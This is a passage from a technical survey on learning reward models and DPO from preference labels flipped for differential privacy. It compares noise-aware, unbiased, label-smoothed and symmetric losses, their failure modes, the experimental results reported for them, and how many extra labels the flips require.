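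The ε > 2LB threshold therefore comes from the earlier method of proof, and the estimator does not fail below it. The newer result still assumes that training finds the best-fitting reward, which gradient descent on a nonconvex loss may not do.

### Use in reward models

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* also trains a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 38,821 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with scores clipped to between −5 and 5. Margins could therefore reach 10, and guaranteed convexity would have required ε above 20. Policies trained against the resulting rewards had win rates of 53.0%, 55.4% and 60.7% at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 2, compared with 53.8% for the starting model. Training at ε = 2 still produced a useful reward, even though it was far outside the range where convexity is guaranteed. The experiment had no uncorrected reward model trained on the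 same flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

Xu, Ye and colleagues use the likelihood inside DPO, with a separate flip probability for each pair. A second model estimates that probability from features such as answer length. When they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a one-billion-parameter model ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. But they flipped a pair whenever a score computed from its features passed a threshold, so the second model could learn to predict which labels were flipped. Randomized response flips labels independently of these features, so these gains don't apply to labels flipped for privacy.

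A correct likelihood also doesn't stop a flexible network from memorizing flipped labels. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with 40% symmetric flips in data where the clean label is always certain. A model that predicts the clean labels perfectly has an average corrected loss of 0.673 on the noisy ones. A network that memorizes every noisy label reaches −log 0.6, or 0.511, so training still rewards memorization after the model has learned the clean labels. They propose reversing the updates whenever the average loss on a batch falls below 0.673. For preferences the right limit is higher, because annotators disagree even before any flips, and a developer who has only the labels after flipping doesn't know how much higher.

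Memorization also distorts estimates of q when a developer has to infer it. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward with the same flip model but an unknown flip rate, and finds that estimates of the rate from the training comparisons are too low. A model that has partly memorized the flipped labels agrees with them more often than it should, which would produce this error. The method therefore fits the reward on four-fifths of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on the rest.

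## The unbiased loss and its failure in flexible models

The noise-aware likelihood corrects the model's prediction and then scores it in the usual way. Another approach keeps the prediction σ(h) and corrects the loss on the stored labels, so that its average over the random flips equals the usual loss on the annotators' original choices.

Write ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) for the usual loss, and take a pair in which the model puts answer A ahead of answer B by a margin h. Let a be the corrected loss when the stored label names A as the winner, and b the corrected loss when it names B. If the annotator preferred A, the average over the flips should be ℓ(h), and if the annotator preferred B, it should be ℓ(−h):

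(1 − q)a + qb = ℓ(h)

qa + (1 − q)b = ℓ(−h)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − q and the second by q, then subtracting, removes b. Since (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, the result is

a = [(1 − q)ℓ(h) − qℓ(−h)]/(1 − 2q),

and b is the same expression with h and −h exchanged. Substituting both into the first equation confirms that the loss is unbiased:

(1 − q)a + qb = [(1 − q)²ℓ(h) − q(1 − q)ℓ(−h) + q(1 − q)ℓ(−h) − q²ℓ(h)]/(1 − 2q)

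= (1 − 2q)ℓ(h)/(1 − 2q) = ℓ(h).

This applies Warner's survey correction to a loss instead of a share. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, introduced the general form for yes-or-no classification, where the two classes may have different flip probabilities. Patrini and colleagues extended it to many classes as backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the flip matrix T. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan applied it to private reward estimation. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan then applied it to DPO, calling the result robust DPO, and pointed out that the same formula works for training an ordinary reward model.

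Both of these preference papers motivate the loss through log-odds. They look for a score for each possible label such that the ratio of the two scores equals the odds of the original choice. The ordinary probabilities σ(h) and σ(−h) also meet this condition, so it does not uniquely determine the loss. Unbiasedness does, because the two equations above have only one solution.

The average equals the clean loss for every set of scores, including wrong ones. The noise-aware likelihood lacks this property, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan consider a drawback. The difference matters when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, the unbiased loss with unlimited labels gives the same scores as clean training.

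### The extra push on every label

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h. Substituting this into the formula gives

unbiased loss = ℓ(h) − qh/(1 − 2q),

where h is now the margin in favour of the answer that the label reports as the winner. The correction is a straight line, so it adds no curvature and the loss stays convex at every q below one half. Natarajan and colleagues show that convexity survives whenever a loss has the same curvature for both labels. The hinge loss, which support-vector machines use, does not meet this condition. Because of this convexity, the error bound that Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove for the unbiased loss holds at every privacy budget above zero.

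The linear term adds a constant push of q/(1 − 2q) towards the reported winner, on top of the ordinary push of 1 − σ(h), which never exceeds 1. The constant push is 0.5 at q = 0.25 and 2 at q = 0.4. Under randomized response, it equals 1/(e^ε − 1).

| Margin for the reported winner | Ordinary push | Noise-aware, q = 0.25 | Unbiased, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.45 |
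| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.51 |

A label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence under the noise-aware likelihood but the most influence under the unbiased loss. The unbiased loss also keeps pushing the model to be more confident in labels it already fits well.

Reversed labels also get the extra push, but in the wrong direction. Suppose the annotator preferred A, the model has A ahead by 3, and q = 0.25. An unreversed label pushes the margin up by 0.55, and a reversed one pushes it down by 1.45. The average push is 0.75 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 1.45, or about 0.05, the same as the clean label would give under the ordinary loss. Without the correction, the average push is lower than the clean one by exactly q, a bias that Jiang and colleagues derive for DPO. In this example, the uncorrected average would be −0.20, so training would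 shrink a margin that the annotator's choice supports.

The corrected average comes at the price of more scatter around it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan calculate the variance of the loss before the division by 1 − 2q. With the division, it is

q(1 − q)[ℓ(h) − ℓ(−h)]²/(1 − 2q)² = q(1 − q)h²/(1 − 2q)².

In the example, the loss is −1.45 for an unreversed label and 4.55 for a reversed one, with an average of 0.05. They note that the variance of the undivided loss stays bounded if the rewards are bounded. Leaving out the division doesn't make learning easier, though, because it shrinks the average loss by the same factor as the noise. The push has a variance of q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)², which doesn't depend on the margin. It is 0.75 at q = 0.25 and 6 at q = 0.4.

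PrivDPO, the training method of Jiang and colleagues, produces the same updates as the unbiased loss without flipping labels. It computes the ordinary push, ψ, from the clean label. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), it replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), and otherwise with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1). These are the two pushes that the unbiased loss gives for an unreversed and a reversed label, with the same probabilities. Jiang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over flipping labels to where it adds the noise. But they compare it with flipped labels trained on the ordinary loss, which lacks the correction, so the advantage in a single update comes from the correction. Where the noise is added does matter for trust, because PrivDPO needs someone to hold the clean labels during training.

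### A loss with no lower limit

The ordinary loss is never negative, but at q = 0.25 the unbiased loss on a single label drops below zero once the margin exceeds about 0.76. It keeps falling as the margin grows, at first by about 0.8 per unit of margin and eventually by about 0.5.

Suppose a pair has several labels and A wins a share f of them. The average unbiased loss is lowest where

σ(h) = (f − q)/(1 − 2q),

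which is Warner's estimate of the original win rate. A margin can only reach it if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a finite minimizer exists only if f is between q and 1 − q. With q = 0.25 and f = 0.8, the estimate is 110%. A survey analyst would report 100% and move on. In training, a higher margin always lowers the loss, which has no minimum.

Such shares are common even when a pair has several labels. If annotators prefer A 90% of the time and q = 0.25, A should win 70% of the stored labels. With ten labels, A wins eight or more about 38% of the time, and the loss for that pair then has no finite minimizer. With a hundred labels, there is still no finite minimizer about 16% of the time.

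Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so f is 1 for the reported winner. The unbiased loss then trains the model towards a target probability of (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) for the reported winner and −q/(1 − 2q) for the other answer. At q = 0.25, these targets are 1.5 and −0.5. A network that can fit each pair separately will keep raising every margin, because no probability can reach a target above 1, and its training loss will go to minus infinity.

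The other losses don't have a finite best margin for a single label either, but their gradients shrink as the margin grows. Suppose a pair's margin starts at zero and each pass over the data changes it by the size of the gradient. After a hundred passes, the ordinary loss produces a margin of about 4.6, while the unbiased loss at q = 0.25 produces one above 50. The unbiased loss also produces margins this large for the reversed labels, so the network ends up contradicting a quarter of the annotators' choices by those margins.

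The proof of unbiasedness still holds, but it applies to scores fixed before the labels were flipped, and a trained network's scores depend on the flips. The guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues accounts for this dependence with a term that measures how well the model can fit random labels. For a network that can fit any labels, that term is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Their lemma also assumes a bounded loss. Both preference papers assume bounded rewards, which rules out the divergence.

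Sharing features between pairs helps keep the loss from decreasing without bound. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss has a finite minimum exactly when, for every choice of weights that gives some pair a nonzero margin, the pairs whose stored labels contradict the model account for more than a fraction q of the total absolute margin. This usually holds with few features and many labels, because flipping alone produces about that fraction even under the true reward, and real disagreement between annotators adds to it. A network that fits the stored labels better than the true reward does can bring the fraction below q.

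Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated this kind of failure in a related problem, learning a class from some labeled members and many unlabeled examples. The standard unbiased loss for this problem subtracts a term to cancel a known error. They trained a small network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The training loss fell below zero. The test loss started lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 150 labeled digits, but ended higher. Their loss on each example was bounded, so bounding the loss limits how far the training loss can fall but does not stop the overfitting.

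### Remedies and the bias they add

One option is to train on each label only once. When training first reaches a label, the current scores do not yet depend on whether it was reversed, so the label's push is unbiased in the sense of the proof. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan analyse such a one-pass method for linear rewards. Jiang and colleagues also train for a single pass, but they do so for privacy, because PrivDPO draws new noise whenever it revisits an example. Storing the flipped labels avoids that privacy problem, but from the second pass on, the scores already depend on them. Stopping after one pass may end training before it reaches the minimum, which leaves the margins too close to their starting values.

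Bounding the rewards keeps the loss finite. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan do this by moving the weights back to the nearest allowed point after every step. With enough labels for each pair, a bound adds no bias as long as every true margin lies within it, but the developer has to guess where to set it. With one label per pair, a network that can fit each pair separately drives every margin to the bound in the direction of its label.

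A penalty on large margins pulls them gradually towards zero instead of imposing a hard bound. Suppose training adds 0.05h² to the loss for each label, with q = 0.25. A pair with a single label then settles at a margin of about 5 instead of diverging. With unlimited labels, a pair with a true margin of 3 settles at 1.44, and one with a true margin of 1 settles at 0.68. The penalty therefore distorts well-measured margins unevenly while still being too weak to prevent the model from memorizing single labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for DPO with linear features when an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. There, regularization increases the curvature of the training loss but adds a bias relative to ordinary training on clean labels.

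The clean loss can't be negative, so Kiryo and colleagues take the part of their loss that estimates the average loss on one class and replace it with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, if the estimate on a small batch falls too low, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. In the digit experiment, this version reached the lowest test loss. With a linear model, it behaved identically to the unbiased loss. The correction can only raise the estimated loss, so it adds a bias, but for a fixed classifier the bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still starts from this estimator.

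For preferences, the equivalent is to stop or reverse the updates whenever the average unbiased loss on a batch becomes negative. This floor of zero is too low to prevent memorization. At q = 0.25, a network that has memorized every stored label reaches an average of zero when its margins are only 0.76, so the floor keeps the margins small but leaves the reversed pairs in the wrong order. When annotators disagree, the true average loss on clean labels is well above zero. It would be 0.58 if every pair had a true margin of 1. The developer would need to know how much annotators really disagree to set a better floor, as with the limit that Toner and Storkey propose for the noise-aware loss.

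The corrected logistic loss diverges because the logistic loss grows only linearly when the model is wrong, so the subtracted term can outweigh it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan note that their correction also works for IPO, a variant of DPO with the loss (βh − 1/2)². This squared loss grows fast enough to have a minimum even after the correction. For a single label at q = 0.25, the correction raises the best value of βh from 0.5 to 1. However, IPO's margins are not Bradley–Terry margins. With unlimited clean labels, βh settles at p − 1/2 instead of at the log-odds of p.

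The unbiased formula can also be used to evaluate a model on held-out flipped labels, because the model's scores don't depend on those labels. It works with any loss, including one that is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. If a reward model agrees with 65% of held-out labels at q = 0.25, its estimated agreement with the original choices is (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 80%. A developer without clean labels can therefore detect when further training starts to make the model worse and stop training at that point.

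### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older and simpler way to make training less confident. Instead of targets of 1 and 0, the model trains towards 1 − q and q:

smoothed loss = (1 − q)ℓ(h) + qℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + qh.

According to Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, Eric Mitchell proposed this version for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO. They show that it is an upper bound on the noise-aware loss. The flips have already pulled the win rates towards one half, and smoothing pulls them further in the same direction, even though it correctly assumes that a stored label is right with probability 1 − q. Smoothing weakens the push towards the reported winner, which the unbiased loss strengthens.

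With enough labels, smoothing has the same effect as flipping every stored label a second time. It multiplies the distance between a win rate and one half by (1 − 2q)² in total, which is equivalent to uncorrected training with a flip probability of 2q(1 − q). For a pair in which annotators prefer A 90% of the time, with q = 0.25:

| Training | Win probability the model learns | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
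| Clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| Flipped labels, uncorrected | 70% | 0.85 |
| Flipped labels, smoothed | 60% | 0.41 |

Smoothing can also worsen ranking errors. In the earlier four-answer example at q = 0.1, uncorrected training puts B 0.10 above A, although A is better. Smoothing widens this gap to 0.24.

Even so, smoothing can help a network that would otherwise memorize its labels. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers after giving random labels to 20% of the training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, smoothing raised a network's accuracy on clean test images from 57.1% to 60.7%. Forward correction, the general form of the noise-aware likelihood, reached 61.3%. Backward correction, the general form of the unbiased loss, lowered accuracy to 53.9%. These runs used about half the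 correction strength the theory prescribes, and backward correction beat ordinary training at much higher strengths.

Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit of smoothing as shrinkage. In a linear model, the term that smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all the weights are zero, so it works like a penalty on large weights. They trained their networks for more than a hundred passes over the data, long enough to memorize wrong labels. As they increased the smoothing from 0 to 0.2, the share of mislabeled training images that a network assigned to the incorrect label fell from 18% to 8%, and the share assigned to the true class rose from 40% to 53%.

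The same mechanism can protect a reward model that trains for many passes with one label per pair. The smoothed loss for a single label has a finite minimum, at a margin of log((1 − q)/q) = ε, or 1.10 at q = 0.25, and memorizing the label can't push the margin beyond that. This helps when q is small and a developer needs only the order of the answers, but smoothing doesn't help recover their values. The image experiments mainly measured accuracy, which depends only on the top-ranked class. In those that also checked the predicted probabilities, light smoothing barely changed the average error, from 0.111 to 0.108, and stronger smoothing raised it to 0.156. Backward correction gave larger errors of 0.214 and 0.266 at the same two strengths.

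Strong privacy requires a high q, which makes smoothing less attractive. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) found that smoothing flattens the predicted probabilities too much at high noise rates, which can make a model less robust.

### Two losses under one name

Some papers print the smoothed loss and call it robust DPO. For example, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, credit robust DPO to Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, but their formula adds the second term instead of subtracting it and omits the division by 1 − 2q. If they ran the formula as printed, the scores they report for rDPO are for label smoothing.

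*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct formula and notes that its denominator is zero when the flip probability is one half. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) also gives the correct formula for ordinary DPO. But when it extends the formula to a variant that scores segments of an answer, it uses the same loss in both terms, without swapping the answers in the second. The flip probability then cancels out, which leaves the uncorrected loss.

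## Losses that recover the order without knowing the flip probability

The noise-aware likelihood and the unbiased loss both contain q. A developer who needs only the order of the answers can use a symmetric loss, which does not. As before, h is the model's margin in favour of the answer that the label reports as the winner. A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values at h and −h always add up to the same constant K:

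ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) = K.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, compare three common examples:

| Loss | Formula | K |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−h) = 1/(1 + e^h) | 1 |
| Ramp | 1/2 − h/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − h | 2 |

### Why flips leave the best scores unchanged

Suppose the model puts the annotator's chosen answer ahead by h. The stored label names that answer with probability 1 − q and the other one with probability q, so the average loss is

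(1 − q)ℓ(h) + qℓ(−h) = (1 − q)ℓ(h) + q[K − ℓ(h)] = (1 − 2q)ℓ(h) + qK.

Flipping multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2q and adds a constant. Both numbers are the same for every pair and every reward function, so when q is below one half, a reward function with a lower expected loss than another on clean labels also has a lower expected loss on flipped labels. The best reward function is therefore the same for every q below one half. This holds for both restricted and flexible models and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model.

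For the logistic loss, the same calculation gives (1 − 2q)ℓ(h) + q[ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h)]. The sum in brackets is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 5.01 at a margin of 5 or −5. Flipping therefore adds a penalty on large margins, which is why uncorrected training shrinks them.

Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling and shifting. Long and Servedio's result about convex losses doesn't apply to it because it has no lower limit. On a version of Long and Servedio's dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, classifiers trained with the unhinged loss made no errors, while those trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h), misclassified 42% of examples on average.

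The two corrections that use q become symmetric losses as q approaches one half. The unbiased loss multiplied by 1 − 2q is (1 − q)ℓ(h) − qℓ(−h), which approaches −h/2, a form of the unhinged loss. The push of the noise-aware likelihood, σ(h + ε) − σ(h), approaches ε·σ(h)σ(−h), which is ε times the push of the sigmoid loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to build symmetric losses from other losses, for any number of classes.

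### Pairs that nobody compared

Having the same best reward function on clean and flipped labels helps only if that function is good. A symmetric loss can rank answers wrongly even without flips. In the earlier four-answer example, A is better than B, but annotators compare only A–C, B–E and E–C. If the better answer of a pair wins with probability p and leads by h, the average sigmoid loss on clean labels is

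p − (2p − 1)σ(h).

This falls as h grows, for any p. Training therefore widens all three gaps without limit, and the loss does not determine whether A ends up above B.

A small penalty on large scores wrongly puts B above A. If training adds 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores to the sum of the three losses, A ends up 4.5 above C and B ends up 6.2 above C. B ends up higher because there are two gaps between B and C but only one between A and C. The logistic loss gets this order right on clean labels because it also recovers the sizes of the gaps, as the noise-aware likelihood does on flipped labels.

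The unhinged loss with a squared penalty gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. This puts A first in the example, but in other datasets it can favour an answer simply because annotators compared it more often.

### From the right order to a better policy

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these losses to reward models and to DPO. Its method, SymPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one.

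They also allow flip rates that depend on whether the annotator preferred the first or the second answer shown. Swapping the two answers in a row and reversing its label leaves the loss unchanged, because the margin and the label both change sign. The loss is therefore the same as if a random half of the rows had been swapped this way, which averages the two flip rates. In their example, annotators prefer the first answer 80% of the time, and those labels never flip. Half of the other labels flip, so the overall flip rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

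This reduction to symmetric noise requires an answer's position to be unrelated to its content. Suppose one model's answers always come first, and labels flip 40% of the time when the annotator preferred the second answer but never otherwise. If annotators prefer the second answer of some pair 60% of the time, only 36% of the stored labels favor that answer, and exchanging rows doesn't restore its majority. Bias towards a particular model's answers, which Nishimori and colleagues give as a motivation, can produce this problem. Randomized response avoids it because its flips are already symmetric.

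Nishimori and colleagues call a reward rank-preserving if it scores one answer above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that, for any β, the best policy for such a reward earns a higher average true reward than the starting model. The proof assumes that the starting model gives every answer some probability and that at least two answers differ in true reward.

This is because the best policy, in closed form, multiplies each answer's starting probability by w = exp(r/β)/Z. These weights average one under the starting model, so the gain in average true reward is the covariance between the true reward and w. Better answers get larger weights, so the covariance is positive.

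The theorem guarantees some improvement, but the amount depends on the margins. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, its average true reward is 1.33. With β = 1, training on rank-preserving rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 raises that average to 1.81, while training on the true rewards raises it to 2.65.

### An unstated condition

A further theorem by Nishimori and colleagues says that minimizing the loss yields a rank-preserving reward. It makes three assumptions:

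- For every pair, the majority of annotators prefer the answer with the higher true reward.
- Every pair has some chance of being compared.
- The loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that the best margin for a single pair points towards the majority's choice.

The proof also relies on a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Calibration concerns the best margin for each pair on its own, but a reward model's margins are always differences between scores. There must therefore be a single set of scores whose differences equal the best margins for all the pairs.

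The sigmoid loss meets this condition in the limit, because multiplying the true rewards by ever larger numbers brings the loss on every pair towards its lowest value. The ramp loss meets it with finite scores, as long as the scores of neighbouring answers are at least 1 apart. The unhinged loss can fail to meet it. If scores must stay within a fixed range, minimising it pushes them to the ends, so the middle of three answers usually ties with the best or the worst.

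Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study ranking positive examples above negative ones and prove that the hinge loss, though calibrated, can fail to produce the best ranking even with unlimited data. In their three-item example, the best margin for each pair is exactly 1, but three items can't all be 1 apart. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) proves more broadly that, for a large family of convex losses on margins, some preference data lead to the wrong order even when direct comparisons reinforce every chain of preferences.

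The unstated condition matters for uncorrected training because flipped labels give margins that aren't additive. As stated, the theorem would guarantee the right order on flipped labels once every pair has some chance of being compared, since the logistic loss is calibrated and symmetric flips don't change which answer has the majority. The four-answer example at q = 0.1 shows that this guarantee can fail. If annotators also compare each of the three missing pairs once for every thousand comparisons of each original pair, all the stated assumptions hold, but B still ranks above A by about 0.09.

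### Experiments

Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, using the digit as the true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped a share of them, and trained a convolutional network for 100 passes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

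| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The theory about unlimited labels doesn't explain the size of these gaps. The experiment paired images at random, so each pair of digits was compared about equally often. Under that condition, uncorrected training also recovers the order if it has enough labels. The logistic loss probably did badly because the network memorized flipped labels over its 100 passes through the data. The sigmoid and ramp losses give less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, which should slow memorization.

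A bounded loss may not be enough. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on one set of examples labeled positive and another labeled negative, which actually contained 65% and 45% positives. On one dataset, the sigmoid loss reached 95.4% balanced accuracy and the logistic loss 80.2%. The savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, reached only 75.9%. The unhinged loss did best on that dataset, at 96.7%, but performed poorly with convolutional networks, as it did on the digits. The researchers suggest this may be because it has no lower limit.

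Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Logistic–sigmoid mix | SymPO, ramp | SymPO, sigmoid |
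|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, none | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
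| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Without added flips, it still leads by 1.3 and 3.0 points, more than half of those margins. The original labels also contain mistakes, so the loss may be correcting for those, or it may suit these training settings better. Each score uses ten random seeds, but these varied only the generated responses, so the scores don't show how much results differ between training runs.

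The comparison with robust DPO is also uncertain. The robust DPO formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas the unbiased loss subtracts it, so the printed version is label smoothing divided by 1 − 2q. The printed formula for conservative DPO swaps the two targets. It can't be the loss used in the experiments, because without flips it would have trained the model towards the rejected answers. The printed formulas therefore don't show which loss produced the robust DPO scores. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

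### What happens to the margins

Symmetric losses do not recover reward values. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the best output for a single example under a calibrated symmetric loss depends only on which label is more likely. A 51% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same output, which is infinite for the sigmoid loss.

In practice, training stops before the margins become infinite, so their size depends on when it stops. Suppose a pair has unlimited labels with q = 0.1, its margin starts at zero, and each step changes the margin by the average push of the sigmoid loss:

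| True margin | Learned margin after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Stronger preferences still produce larger margins at any given training step, but the proportions between the margins are wrong and keep changing as training continues. A penalty on large scores keeps the margins finite, but their size then depends on the penalty. Flips also affect the margins again, because they multiply the loss by 1 − 2q and leave the penalty unchanged. The effect is the same as training on clean labels with the penalty's strength divided by 1 − 2q.

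The noise-aware likelihood avoids this problem even when q is close to one half, where its gradient for each label is almost the same as that of the sigmoid loss. The small difference between the two gradients always pulls the margin towards zero. The much larger gradients from flipped and unflipped labels mostly cancel out, and on average the remainder balances this pull at the true margin, so training stops there.

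### Whether order is enough

Picking the best of several sampled answers requires only that the model order them correctly, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* calls order consistency. The paper also proves that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotations will usually agree with the true order. This bound is of little use for deliberately flipped labels, because no model can be expected to match more than a fraction 1 − q of new labels, and the bound guarantees nothing once q reaches 1/16 (ε = 2.7). A better argument is that a loss of 1 for each wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise is symmetric, so for any q below one half, the model that agrees most often with the flipped labels also agrees most often with the original choices.

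When a developer trains a policy with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward model needs to recover the size of the margins between answers as well as their order. Suppose β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers whose true margin is 0.1. The best policy gives the better answer 52% of the time. A policy trained with the margin of 3.5 that the sigmoid loss reaches after 1,000 steps gives it 97% of the time. Average true reward rises by 0.05, as the policy-improvement theorem guarantees, but the drift penalty rises by 0.56, so the trained policy is worse than the starting model by the developer's objective.

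Changing β can't correct this for all pairs. After 1,000 steps, the learned margin is 35 times too large for the pair with a true margin of 0.1, but only 2.2 times too large for the pair with a true margin of 3.

SymPO's loss includes β, but β doesn't limit drift the way it does in the closed form. With the sigmoid loss, further training keeps increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The ramp loss stops increasing it once the implicit margin reaches 1. At β = 0.1, training can still multiply the starting model's odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 22,000, whether annotators preferred it slightly or strongly.

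## How many more labels are needed

The noise-aware likelihood and the unbiased loss both recover the true margins when labels are unlimited. Flips make estimates from a limited number of labels less accurate, so a developer has to collect more to compensate.

The simplest case is a single pair that annotators find evenly matched. Warner's correction estimates the original win rate as (f − q)/(1 − 2q), where f is A's share of the stored labels. Reversing some results of a fair coin still gives a fair coin, so f varies exactly as much as it would without flips. Dividing by 1 − 2q then makes the random error 1/(1 − 2q) times as large. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes

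1/(1 − 2q)² = [(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)]²

times as many. With 100 clean labels, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Flipped labels need these numbers for the same accuracy:

| Privacy budget ε | Flip probability q | Labels per clean label | Labels for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1.7 | 172 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 4.7 | 468 |
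| 0.5 | 0.378 | 17 | 1,667 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 400 | about 40,000 |

When ε is small, 1 − 2q is close to ε/2 and the multiplier is close to 4/ε², so halving the privacy budget ε quadruples the number of labels needed. The multiplier is larger for pairs where one response is strongly preferred.

A set of n flipped labels is worth about (1 − 2q)²n clean ones, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* calls the effective sample size. By this measure, the 38,821 comparisons in that paper's experiment were worth about 22,500 clean labels at ε = 2, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 97 at ε = 0.1. With so few effective labels at ε = 0.1, it is not surprising that the policy trained there did no better than the starting model.

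### Error bounds for linear rewards

A reward model estimates many numbers at once, and each comparison carries a little information about several of them. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan work out the cost of flips when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. They prove that, for any method that learns from locally private labels, the squared error is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

This leaves out constant factors, and the error is again measured on the margins of the compared pairs. The first term is the error that remains with clean labels, and the second is the error added by privacy. The two terms are equal at ε = 0.69, and the second is larger when ε is smaller.

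They also prove that the unbiased loss comes close to this limit. Its root-mean-square error is at most of order

(1/γ) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n),

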